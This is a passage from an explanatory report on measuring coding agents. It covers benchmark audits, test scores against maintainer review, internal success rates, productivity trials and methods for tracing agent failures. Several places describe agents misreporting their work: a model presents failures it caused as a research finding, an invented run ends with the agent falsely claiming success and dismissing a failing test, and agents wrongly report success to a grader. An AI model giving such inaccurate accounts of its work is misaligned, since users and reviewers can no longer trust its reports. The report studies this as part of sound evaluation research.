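Ganhotra argues that this kind of information should be public alongside every score, and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what steps were taken against leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also have to give a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. In the invented example, readers would see that B leads A by 68 to 63 overall but scores 80%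 to A's 90% on the sound tasks.

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

Some developers already disclose part of what Ganhotra wants. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and left the suspect problems out of its headline numbers. For its own benchmark, *SWE Atlas* checked whether agents' solutions reproduced the original human code and found too little resemblance to suggest word-for-word memorisation, though it acknowledges that this doesn't rule out leakage.

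Such disclosure is far from standard. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers on how fully they described their evaluations, including the harness, model settings and costs. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none gave the cost of running the models. Only one person did the scoring, so the average is rough. The scores also cover how researchers ran the tests rather than whether the tasks were sound, so Ganhotra's trail would have to include more than the scored items.

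One objection is that publishing the details spoils the tasks. If an audit states that a hidden test expects `edit_only`, future models may learn this from the audit. OpenAI itself advises benchmark makers to protect their data with passwords. It also advises developers to filter their training data for canary strings, which are unique markers that identify benchmark files.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the audit reveals. A list of faulty tasks, with the general type of fault in each, is enough for anyone to recalculate a score and gives away almost nothing about the solutions. OpenAI published no such list for either of its two audits, although the fixes for the public tasks were already online. The exact details missing from a task's instructions are more sensitive. But if the maintainers add them to the instructions, as they did for SWE-Bench Pro V2, every agent receives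 them and publishing them reveals nothing extra. Weak tests are a harder case, because describing the gap in a test tells people how to pass it without doing the work. It would be safer to repair or remove those tasks before publishing the details.

The objection is strongest for private benchmarks, whose main advantage is that models haven't seen the tasks. Their owners could still publish the number and types of faults, let outside reviewers inspect the tasks in confidence, and release the full details once they retire a task.

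Secrecy also makes grading errors harder to find. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 failed changes, and Yu and colleagues regraded 11,041 successful ones. They could do this because the teams on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had published their agents' work, and final scores alone would not have been enough. The risk of spoiling tasks is a good reason to withhold some details, at least for a while, but a published score should still come with an account of which tasks are faulty.

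## Passing the tests and finishing the job

Even good tests check only part of a job. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an error in a company's billing code. Tests can show that the new code charges the right amounts, but not whether the developer's colleagues will be able to maintain it or whether the company has refunded the customers it overcharged.

### Three standards of completion

People may say that an agent completed a task when they mean only that its change passes the tests, which is what a resolve rate counts. They may also mean that the change is mergeable, that is, the software's maintainers would accept it as it stands. Maintainers read the code as well as running it, and they may object to missing documentation, an unfamiliar style or unrelated edits. Or people may mean that the job is finished and the person who asked for it has nothing left to do.

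In the SymPy example, moving one line fixed the crash and made the tests pass. A maintainer might also want a new test, so that the crash can't return unnoticed. The user who reported the bug would still have to wait for a release with the fix.

When several people maintain a piece of software, a change normally has to be mergeable for the job to be finished, and it has to pass the tests to be mergeable. But a program written for personal use may be finished even if no maintainer would accept its code. A maintainer may also accept a fix that fails a hidden test if the only cause is a different function name, as in the pylint task.

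Most published scores measure whether changes pass tests, because that is the easiest standard to check: a program can grade thousands of runs. Under stricter standards, a maintainer has to read every change, and often only the person who made the request knows how much work remained. Studies that use these standards therefore tend to be small or to rely on someone's classification of the outcomes.

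### METR's 2025 comparison of tests and human review

In August 2025, METR published a comparison of test results with human review on 18 issues from two open-source projects, the 8-million-line JavaScript library stdlib-js and the much smaller hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, averaging 1.3 hours. One issue was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The developer who originally wrote the function had also written 26 tests for it.

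Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in the simple ReAct harness, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes, each for a different issue, and found that the project could not merge any of them without substantial extra work. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem, and every change had at least three of them:

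| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four changes, so each one counts for 25 percentage points and small differences between the columns mean nothing. As expected, the changes that passed were much more likely to do what the issue asked, but they had most of the other problems about as often as the changes that failed.

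The reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to make each change mergeable. Their estimates averaged 42 minutes for all 15 changes and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests. The original developers took 78 minutes on average to do the whole job, so a change that passed still left about a third of the work. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, but they suggest that the break-even rule, which assumes that a person redoes failed work from scratch, overstates how much work a person must do after some failures.

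Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. Both projects also have stricter documentation and testing rules than many companies, and the agent received no feedback that would have let it correct an omission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so the result is now mainly useful as an early sign that test scores and human judgments could differ widely.

### What maintainers would have merged

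METR's staff may not judge a change as the project's own developers would. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs) for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The changes came from existing runs of five models: three older Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 to check how often good work fails the tests.

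The maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches in the same way, without knowing which ones they were. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%, so some of the rejections must reflect the reviewer's taste or standards that have changed since the original merge. They judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so roughly half of the rejected ones needed only modest changes.

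To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

The two gaps together imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after adjusting for how often they also rejected human work. The maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the changes that passed the tests, or about 42% after the same adjustment, which METR summarises as roughly half.

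That 42% is uncertain because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches and could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted share of rejected changes runs from about 28% to 51%. Maintainers still turn down AI-written changes more often than human ones throughout the range, but "half" is near the top of it.

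#### Why they said no

Maintainers could reject a change for poor code quality, for breaking other code or for failing to resolve the issue. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The tests were too weak to catch these errors, the same flaw that Yu and colleagues exposed by strengthening the tests. But even much better tests would not normally detect problems with style or readability.

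The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in the changes that passed. The acceptance rate barely rose with Claude Opus 4, though many more attempts passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so two models with similar test scores could leave a maintainer with quite different amounts of cleanup.

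#### How fair was the review?

The agents benefited because the researchers removed stray debugging files from the changes and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the changes that passed METR's earlier comparison. But each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas developers usually revise a patch before a project merges it. A maintainer might also have recognised an old human patch, which could have put the agents at a disadvantage. METR therefore doesn't present the results as evidence of a basic limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions would probably prevent many of the rejections.

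METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked 31 such changes, from 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected work on one task. Aggarwal and Hu suspected that 23% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that were too strict. Their figure may be higher partly because they flagged any task on which some reasonable fix would fail, even if no agent had submitted that fix. METR's check was also small, wasn't a random sample and covered only three projects. If METR's assumption is wrong more often than the check found, the true acceptance rates are higher than reported.

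It is unclear from the study whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Across the five models, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

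METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. This gap looks far larger than the gap in scores because success falls slowly as these tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate greatly shortens the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The benchmark's tasks also cover a narrow range of lengths, which makes both horizons imprecise.

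The Decoder points out that the study included none of the models behind the late-2025 change in opinion. It also reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said agents can quickly close even a two- to tenfold gap if their abilities double every three to six months. In Cognition's more recent FrontierCode, even the top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, failed at least one of the maintainers' blocking checks on between 35% and 54.5% of its attempts. These results show that the strongest agents still produce many changes that a maintainer would send back. They don't show that the gap has stayed the same, because FrontierCode's tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified.

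### Private company code

A company's engineers work with code that models have not seen in training and handle requests that concern the business as much as the software. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes a benchmark built from production codebases licensed from other businesses. One runs an events app with more than 200,000 users, and another processes bank statements.

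In one task, the agent must fix a billing service that issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some get the rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and others collect no tax. Exempt customers must never be charged tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. After a customer pays, the code must also file the sale with the tax service. The agent receives all this in a single paragraph and must work out how the existing code handles invoices.

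Specific Labs tested eight agents on ten tasks. Each agent ran each task eight times, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 33.8%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol came last, at 16.2%. It also ran in Codex, so the gap between it and Astra probably comes mostly from the model.

Ten tasks are too few to rank agents that score close together. Each agent made 80 attempts, and the top two were four successes, or five percentage points, apart. The standard error of the best score would be about five points if all 80 attempts were independent, and about 15 if every run of a given task ended the same way, because the 80 attempts would then carry no more information than ten. The actual standard error is probably between the two.

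Specific Labs, a commercial company, chose the codebases, built the tasks and graded the results. Outsiders can't easily check the tasks because the code is private. The company says the instructions are "slightly underspecified", but that the missing details are reasonably discoverable in the code and surrounding tools. An engineer in a real company could ask a colleague about an unclear point, so some failures may come from a wrong guess rather than an inability to do the work.

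Real-SWE's low scores are consistent with results from other tests that use realistic assignments, such as SWE-CoWork. But Real-SWE relies on automated grading, so a billing fix could pass and still be too untidy for the company to accept. Someone might also have to correct the invoices already sent without tax.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmarks use tasks that someone selected for testing. A company can also look at the work its employees actually give to agents, as OpenAI did in a report on its own researchers published on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

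| Estimated human time | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differed even more between types of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users. An average of the two rates would be a poor guide for a researcher deciding which tasks to give an agent.

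These figures come closer to measuring finished work than test scores do, because they cover real requests and count only successes that needed no human intervention. Someone may still have had to repair or tidy the result afterwards. The figures also leave out useful work that an agent completed with some help, which was common on the longer tasks in OpenAI's September report. An agent that needs one correction in a day's work may still save its user several hours.

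#### How OpenAI decided what counted as success

For the September report, OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI system that investigated sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It could judge only the sessions where it found evidence of the true outcome, and OpenAI excluded uncertain cases from the results. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable, though the March and October rates both come from the newer method.

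Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change a success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The published rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If failures leave clearer traces than successes, the published rate is too low. If users abandon failed work without comment, those failures are left out as uncertain and the rate is too high. A classifier may also count a failed task as a success because the agent wrongly reported success.

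The human times are also estimates. METR times people on many of its own tasks, but nobody timed a person on these, so a task in the two-to-four-hour band might take a researcher one hour or six.

#### Researchers choose what to delegate

Every model gets the same tasks on a benchmark, but OpenAI's researchers could change what they asked for between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement, and OpenAI gives a similar warning.

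The effect could be large. An agent that succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks would have an overall success rate of 30% if monitoring made up 10% of researchers' requests and serving the rest. If monitoring grew to 40% of requests, the overall rate would rise to 47%, even though the agent's success rate on each kind of task stayed the same.

There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. In the September report, OpenAI sorted the text that agents produced by type of work and found notable increases in monitoring runs and technical help between January and August. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. As people learn to trust an agent, they may give it harder work, which lowers its success rate and hides some of its progress. Unless OpenAI repeats a fixed set of tasks each month, nobody can tell how much of the rise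 from 23% to 46% comes from better agents.

The agents almost certainly did improve, because fixed tests show large gains over the same months. The October rates are most useful as a record of what happened when experienced users at a company that builds these agents chose the tasks themselves, so a company that gave agents every two-to-four-hour task should not expect the same 46% rate.

Success rates from different companies may not measure the same thing either. The Rundown AI also reports that, by Anthropic's calculation, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad request under human supervision, so an agent could lead a task and still leave the last and hardest part to a person. The measure also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's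 own ratings.

### Epoch AI's employee standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. For each task, it wrote a rubric listing what it would expect from a person doing the job. Epoch could reasonably hand over a task only to a model that scored 100%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reported that none of six models met this standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of general ability.

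*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the models also fell short. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. The tasks ranged from coding and data analysis to graphic design and planning research, and the models did better when the task was clearly defined.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on AI models. It set the models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This is worse than leaving the experiment unfinished, because a reader in a hurry might have believed the conclusion. In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean and simple one.

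A score of 65% doesn't mean the models can do 65% of the work, because they may meet the easier items, such as suggesting a promising research direction, and miss the harder ones, such as turning it into a workable experiment. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected each of these results or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it.

Human work doesn't always meet such a demanding standard at the first attempt either. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches they saw. An employee whose draft falls short gets comments and produces a better one, so a test that stops at the first draft may make agents look less useful than they are. But the reviewer has to spend time finding the mistakes, and the pilot experiment shows how easily a mistake can be taken for a result.

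Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the scores. Epoch removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps replacing tasks as models master them, "no model meets the standard" could stay true for years while models take over more of the staff's work. The removed task is as informative as the remaining ones because it shows that an agent can be good enough for practical use at one narrow kind of work while failing at a closely related one, designing a chart in Epoch's style.

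### Measuring the time saved

Success rates don't measure how much time people save, because that also depends on how long they spend writing requests, checking results and fixing mistakes.

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on issues in their own projects. METR randomly chose the issues on which they could use AI, and the developers took longer on those issues. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

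METR's comparison of tests and human review helps explain the slowdown, because its 18 issues came from this trial. Repairing the agent's change would have taken an estimated 42 minutes on average, compared with the 78 minutes a person had taken to do the whole job. If writing the request, waiting and reading the result took more than the remaining 36 minutes, using the agent would have been slower than working by hand. This can only be part of the explanation, because the developers in the trial worked alongside their AI tools instead of leaving an agent alone to produce a complete change.

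#### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR repeated the study with newer models, and the data suggested that AI now made developers noticeably faster. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, concluded that the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

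If developers keep tasks that AI would speed up out of a study, the measured saving will be too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to one hour but doesn't help with the rest. AI would reduce the total from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer leaves out four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, six tasks remain. AI reduces their total from 24 hours to 21, so the measured saving is only 12.5%.

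Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. A developer who needs an hour per task by hand might start three agents together and finish all three tasks two hours later. Each task then takes twice as long from start to finish, but the developer completes one every 40 minutes on average. The Rundown AI reported that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

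#### The November 2026 pilot

Later that year, METR tried a design that avoids both problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the work that AI would help with most. The task was to speed up a model fine-tuning script as much as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to give up AI. Each participant had eight hours of working time, not counting time spent waiting for an agent.

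The participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This doesn't show how much either model speeds up work compared with using no AI. The speed-up also depends on how quickly progress slows down on the task. If the last few hours with Opus 4.6 made the script only slightly faster, the two groups' final scripts could be almost equally good despite the 1.8-fold speed-up.

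The study was a pilot, mainly meant to try out the method, and it used only one task. That task also suits agents unusually well, because timing the script shows which changes help, as it did with Shopify's template engine. There is less reason to expect the same speed-up on work whose quality is harder to measure, such as designing an experiment.

In a survey in OpenAI's report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes. The survey had 101 respondents and asked about a hypothetical choice. In interviews, researchers still complained about agents' poor research judgment and about "AI slop". Researchers can hold both views because an agent that does hours of routine work can be very valuable even if they wouldn't trust it to decide what to work on.

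Saving time on individual tasks also doesn't necessarily speed up a whole project, since the steps that agents can't do may hold it up. METR looked at the overall pace of progress instead in an external assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

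## Repeated failures and how their causes are found

When an agent fails a task, the cheapest way to start looking for the cause is to run it again. If it succeeds, the first failure may have been due to chance, and the user only needed a retry. If it keeps failing, the cause is probably in the task, the agent or the test, and more retries are likely to waste money until someone finds it.

### Telling repeated failures from bad luck

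An agent that succeeds half the time on a task has only about a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶) of failing it six times in a row, so six straight failures suggest a cause other than chance. They don't prove one, because on a benchmark with 200 such tasks, the agent would still fail about three of them six times by luck. Six failures also don't show that the agent can never succeed, since an agent with a 30% chance of success would fail six times in a row about 12% of the time.

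Two or three reruns are often enough to decide whether a failure deserves investigation. For example, GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If these thirds were exact and GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each task with mixed results, the probability that it always fails a given task would be two in three after one failure, 80% after two, 89% after three and 98% after six. These figures are slightly too high, because METR ran each task only about six times, and some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" failed probably have a small chance of success.

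In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) screened failures this way before trying to explain them. Their agents ran on small models and did office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries. Canale and Soulis repeated each of 124 failed attempts twice, and in 78 cases the agent failed at least once more. They then restarted each of these 78 runs from partway through five times, and kept the 62 in which the agent succeeded at most once. The other half of the original failures were too unstable to be worth diagnosing. A stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, passed 92% of its first attempts at similar tasks. Only three of its failures repeated, and even those runs succeeded in most of their restarts.

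Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent model failures come from elsewhere in the system. A hidden test that requires a function name the task never gave will fail otherwise correct code every time, and so will a harness that can't start the program. When a failure repeats, it makes sense to check the test and the working environment before studying the agent's decisions.

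Failures can also repeat across agents. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All 19 agents failed the same 55 tasks, 12 of which needed changes to at most ten lines in a single file. The strongest agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgment about the software's structure, with the agent usually treating a symptom instead of the cause.

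One of these tasks concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, a figure's resolution doubled every time a user saved and reloaded it. The human fix adds three lines so that matplotlib saves the original value. The agent instead edited four files to try to stop the display code from doubling the value at all.

Faulty tests may explain some of the 12 failures. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 couldn't solve consistently. The 12 tasks also had about twice as many fail-to-pass tests, on average, as equally small tasks that every agent solved. Mehtiyev and Assunção judged the agents' work against the human fix, so their analysis doesn't show whether a different fix should have passed.

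### From a failing test back to its cause

The most noticeable error in a trajectory often results from a much earlier one. In an invented example, customers who use a discount code at an online shop pay the right price, but their confirmation e-mail shows the full price. The codebase contains two pricing files, one for the current shop and one left over from an older version.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
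|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for "discount" | Two files, `old_shop/pricing.py` and `orders/pricing.py` |
| 2 | Opens the old file without checking which one the e-mail code uses | A discount function that looks incomplete |
| 3 | Runs a script but mistypes its name | "File not found" |
| 4 | Runs the script under the right name | The full price |
| 5 | Edits the discount function in the old file | No error |
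| 6 | Runs the script again | The discounted price |
| 7–11 | Tidies the edit and writes documentation | No errors |
| 12 | Runs the project's tests | The e-mail test fails: expected 90.00, got 100.00 |
| 13 | Edits the layout of the e-mail and reruns the test | The same failure |
| 14 | Reports that the discount works and that the failing test is unrelated | The run ends |

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for diagnosing such a run. The reader first marks every error, including those that do no lasting harm. In this run, these are the choice of file at step 2, the typing mistake at step 3, which the agent corrects at once, the misdiagnosis at step 13 and the false report at step 14. The reader then looks for the critical failure step, which is the earliest error in the chain of causes from which the agent does not recover. Here it is step 2, ten steps before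 any test fails.

Next, the reader names the type of error. At step 2, the agent assumed that the shop still used the old file and never checked. A developer who looked only at step 12 might tell the agent to read test failures more carefully, which could help it recover. Telling the agent to trace which code produces the e-mail before editing anything would prevent the error.

### Testing a diagnosis by running again

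So far, the diagnosis is only plausible. To test it, the developer restores the codebase and the conversation to their state just before step 2, replaces that step with one that opens `orders/pricing.py`, and lets the agent continue. Because the outcome depends partly on chance, the developer does this five times, and also continues the run from the original step 2 five times.

Suppose the agent succeeds in four of the five runs with the new step and in none with the original. If the change made no difference, all four successes would occur in runs with the new step only about 2% of the time. The result supports the diagnosis, but the new step also gave the agent the answer. To find out whether a general instruction would help, the developer has to add one and rerun this task and similar ones from the beginning.

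The restarts with the original step are essential because an agent can succeed on a second try without any correction. It did so 27.7% of the time when Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps. A developer who made a useless change and reran the agent once could therefore mistake a wrong diagnosis for a correct one more than a quarter of the time. Canale and Soulis used the restarts with the original step to score how well 13 models could diagnose the 62 stable failures. Each model read a failed run, picked one step and proposed a replacement action. The model's score was the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when restarted from the same point with the original action.

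The best-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the 62 runs could not be repaired by any model.

Two diagnoses of one failed run pointed to almost the same step, but only one led to a fix that helped. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete e-mail about compensation. Seven models replaced it with a better one, and the agent then succeeded in all five restarts, compared with one in five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, from 2.66 to 12.26, and the agent's successes fell from three in five restarts to none.

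Successful repair at a step doesn't prove that the step was the original cause. In the invented example, looking up the source of the e-mail's price at step 13 might also make the run succeed. Shah (2026) describes a related difficulty in *Causal Agent Replay*. When the model chooses again at a given step, it also makes new choices at every later step, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome significantly. In the example, this could be step 13, the agent's last good chance to recover, whereas Barke and colleagues' definition gives step 2, the error to prevent.

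Some failures require two errors. Suppose the discount run fails only if the agent both chooses the wrong file and misreads the failing test, and that it makes each error 30% of the time when it repeats that step. If it repeats either step while the other error stays in place, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, so each error seems to account for 70 points. If it repeats both steps, the rate falls to 9%, a drop of 91 points, which is less than the 140 points obtained by adding the two separate effects.

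Shah divides the effect with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each error's contribution over the possible orders of repeating the choices. An error contributes 70 points if the agent repeats that choice first (100% to 30%) and 21 if it repeats it second (30% to 9%), for an average of 45.5. In an artificial case with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real runs is unclear.

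Reruns also require restoring the earlier state exactly. That is fairly easy for a codebase on an isolated machine, but much harder if the agent has already sent e-mails or changed a live database. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that makes the same kind of replacement and looks for the smallest change that turns a failure into a success.

### How AgentRx finds the critical step

Reading runs by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, or 62.5 hours on all 170 failed runs. Three annotators began with runs from three settings: customer service for a shop, diagnosing faults in cloud services, and open-ended tasks involving websites and files. They wrote a short description of every error and merged similar ones until they found no new kinds of failure in new runs.

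This process produced nine types of failure. The agent may depart from its instructions or plan, invent information, call a tool incorrectly, misread a tool's output or misunderstand the user's goal. The user may leave out necessary information or ask for something that no tool can do. A safety or access rule may block the agent, or a system may fail. The annotators then stopped revising the definitions and applied them to 45 runs from other collections, including some from software development.

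The program AgentRx automates the diagnosis. It turns the tools' specifications and any written policy into checks, and adds more as it goes through the run. For example, when one agent reported that a shop had 11 T-shirt options, AgentRx wrote a check that recounted them in the shop's data. A language model then uses the run and a log of failed checks to identify the critical failure step and the type of failure.

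| | Customer service | Cloud faults | Web and files | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 39 | 42 | 44 | 45 |
| Median number of steps | 36 | 3 | 33 | 10 |
| Model alone finds the critical step | 29.9% | 80.2% | 32.6% | 51.9% |
| AgentRx finds the critical step | 42.7% | 82.5% | 36.4% | 61.5% |

AgentRx does best on the cloud faults, where the median run has only three steps and even a random guess would often be right. On the two sets of long runs, it finds the exact step less than half the time. These are the best results from several versions of the program, and the best version differed between settings, so someone who had to choose a version in advance would probably do a little worse.

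Some of AgentRx's mistakes resemble the one a hurried developer might make in the discount example. In one run, the agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around the missing file. A safety rule blocked it much later, and AgentRx mistook the block for the cause of the failure. AgentRx still helps narrow down where a person should look, and its cheaper form costs about 18 cents per run.

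An earlier classification, MAST, helped start this line of research. In it, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, covering system design, coordination between agents and the checking of their work. MAST describes patterns across many runs, while AgentRx looks for the critical step in a single run. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST runs, it assigned 7.6% of them a failure type that MAST doesn't have.

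### Failures begin early and show late

*Failure as a Process*, published in July 2026 by Zhao and colleagues, examines 1,184 failed runs, all by coding agents. The runs come from seven models in three harnesses, working on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. For each run, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of failure.

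In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, and half had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign typically came around step 16, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The median number of steps in which to correct the error was only one. This is smaller than the five-step gap between steps 7 and 12 because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. In 39% of the runs, the decisive error left no step for recovery, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. "No recovery" means only that the agent did not recover, since the researchers did not restart the runs to see whether it could have.

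In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when Git, the program that records changes to code, reported that the folder was not a repository.

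Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause:

| Error type | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The agent acted on an assumption it had not checked | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable approach but couldn't carry it out | 8.8% |
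| Environment blocker | Something outside the agent stopped it | 8.8% |
| Output misreading | It misunderstood a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal | It continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Premature action | It acted before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

In about 58% of the runs, the agent neglected or misused information it already had. The discount example would belong here, as a false premise. This suggests that simple checks, such as confirming the current folder before writing files, could prevent many failures. Even so, the agents might not have finished all of these tasks, because an agent that avoided one false premise might have failed later for lack of knowledge.

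Agents also tended to keep working long after their runs had gone wrong. In 24% of the failures, the agent mostly tried to fix the wrong problem, as at step 13 of the discount example. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps that agents took after the point of no recovery.

Agents received error signals about equally often in successful and failed runs, but they responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may arise because the study counted responses in failed runs only if they came before the point of no recovery, which gave agents less time to respond.

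### How much the labels can support

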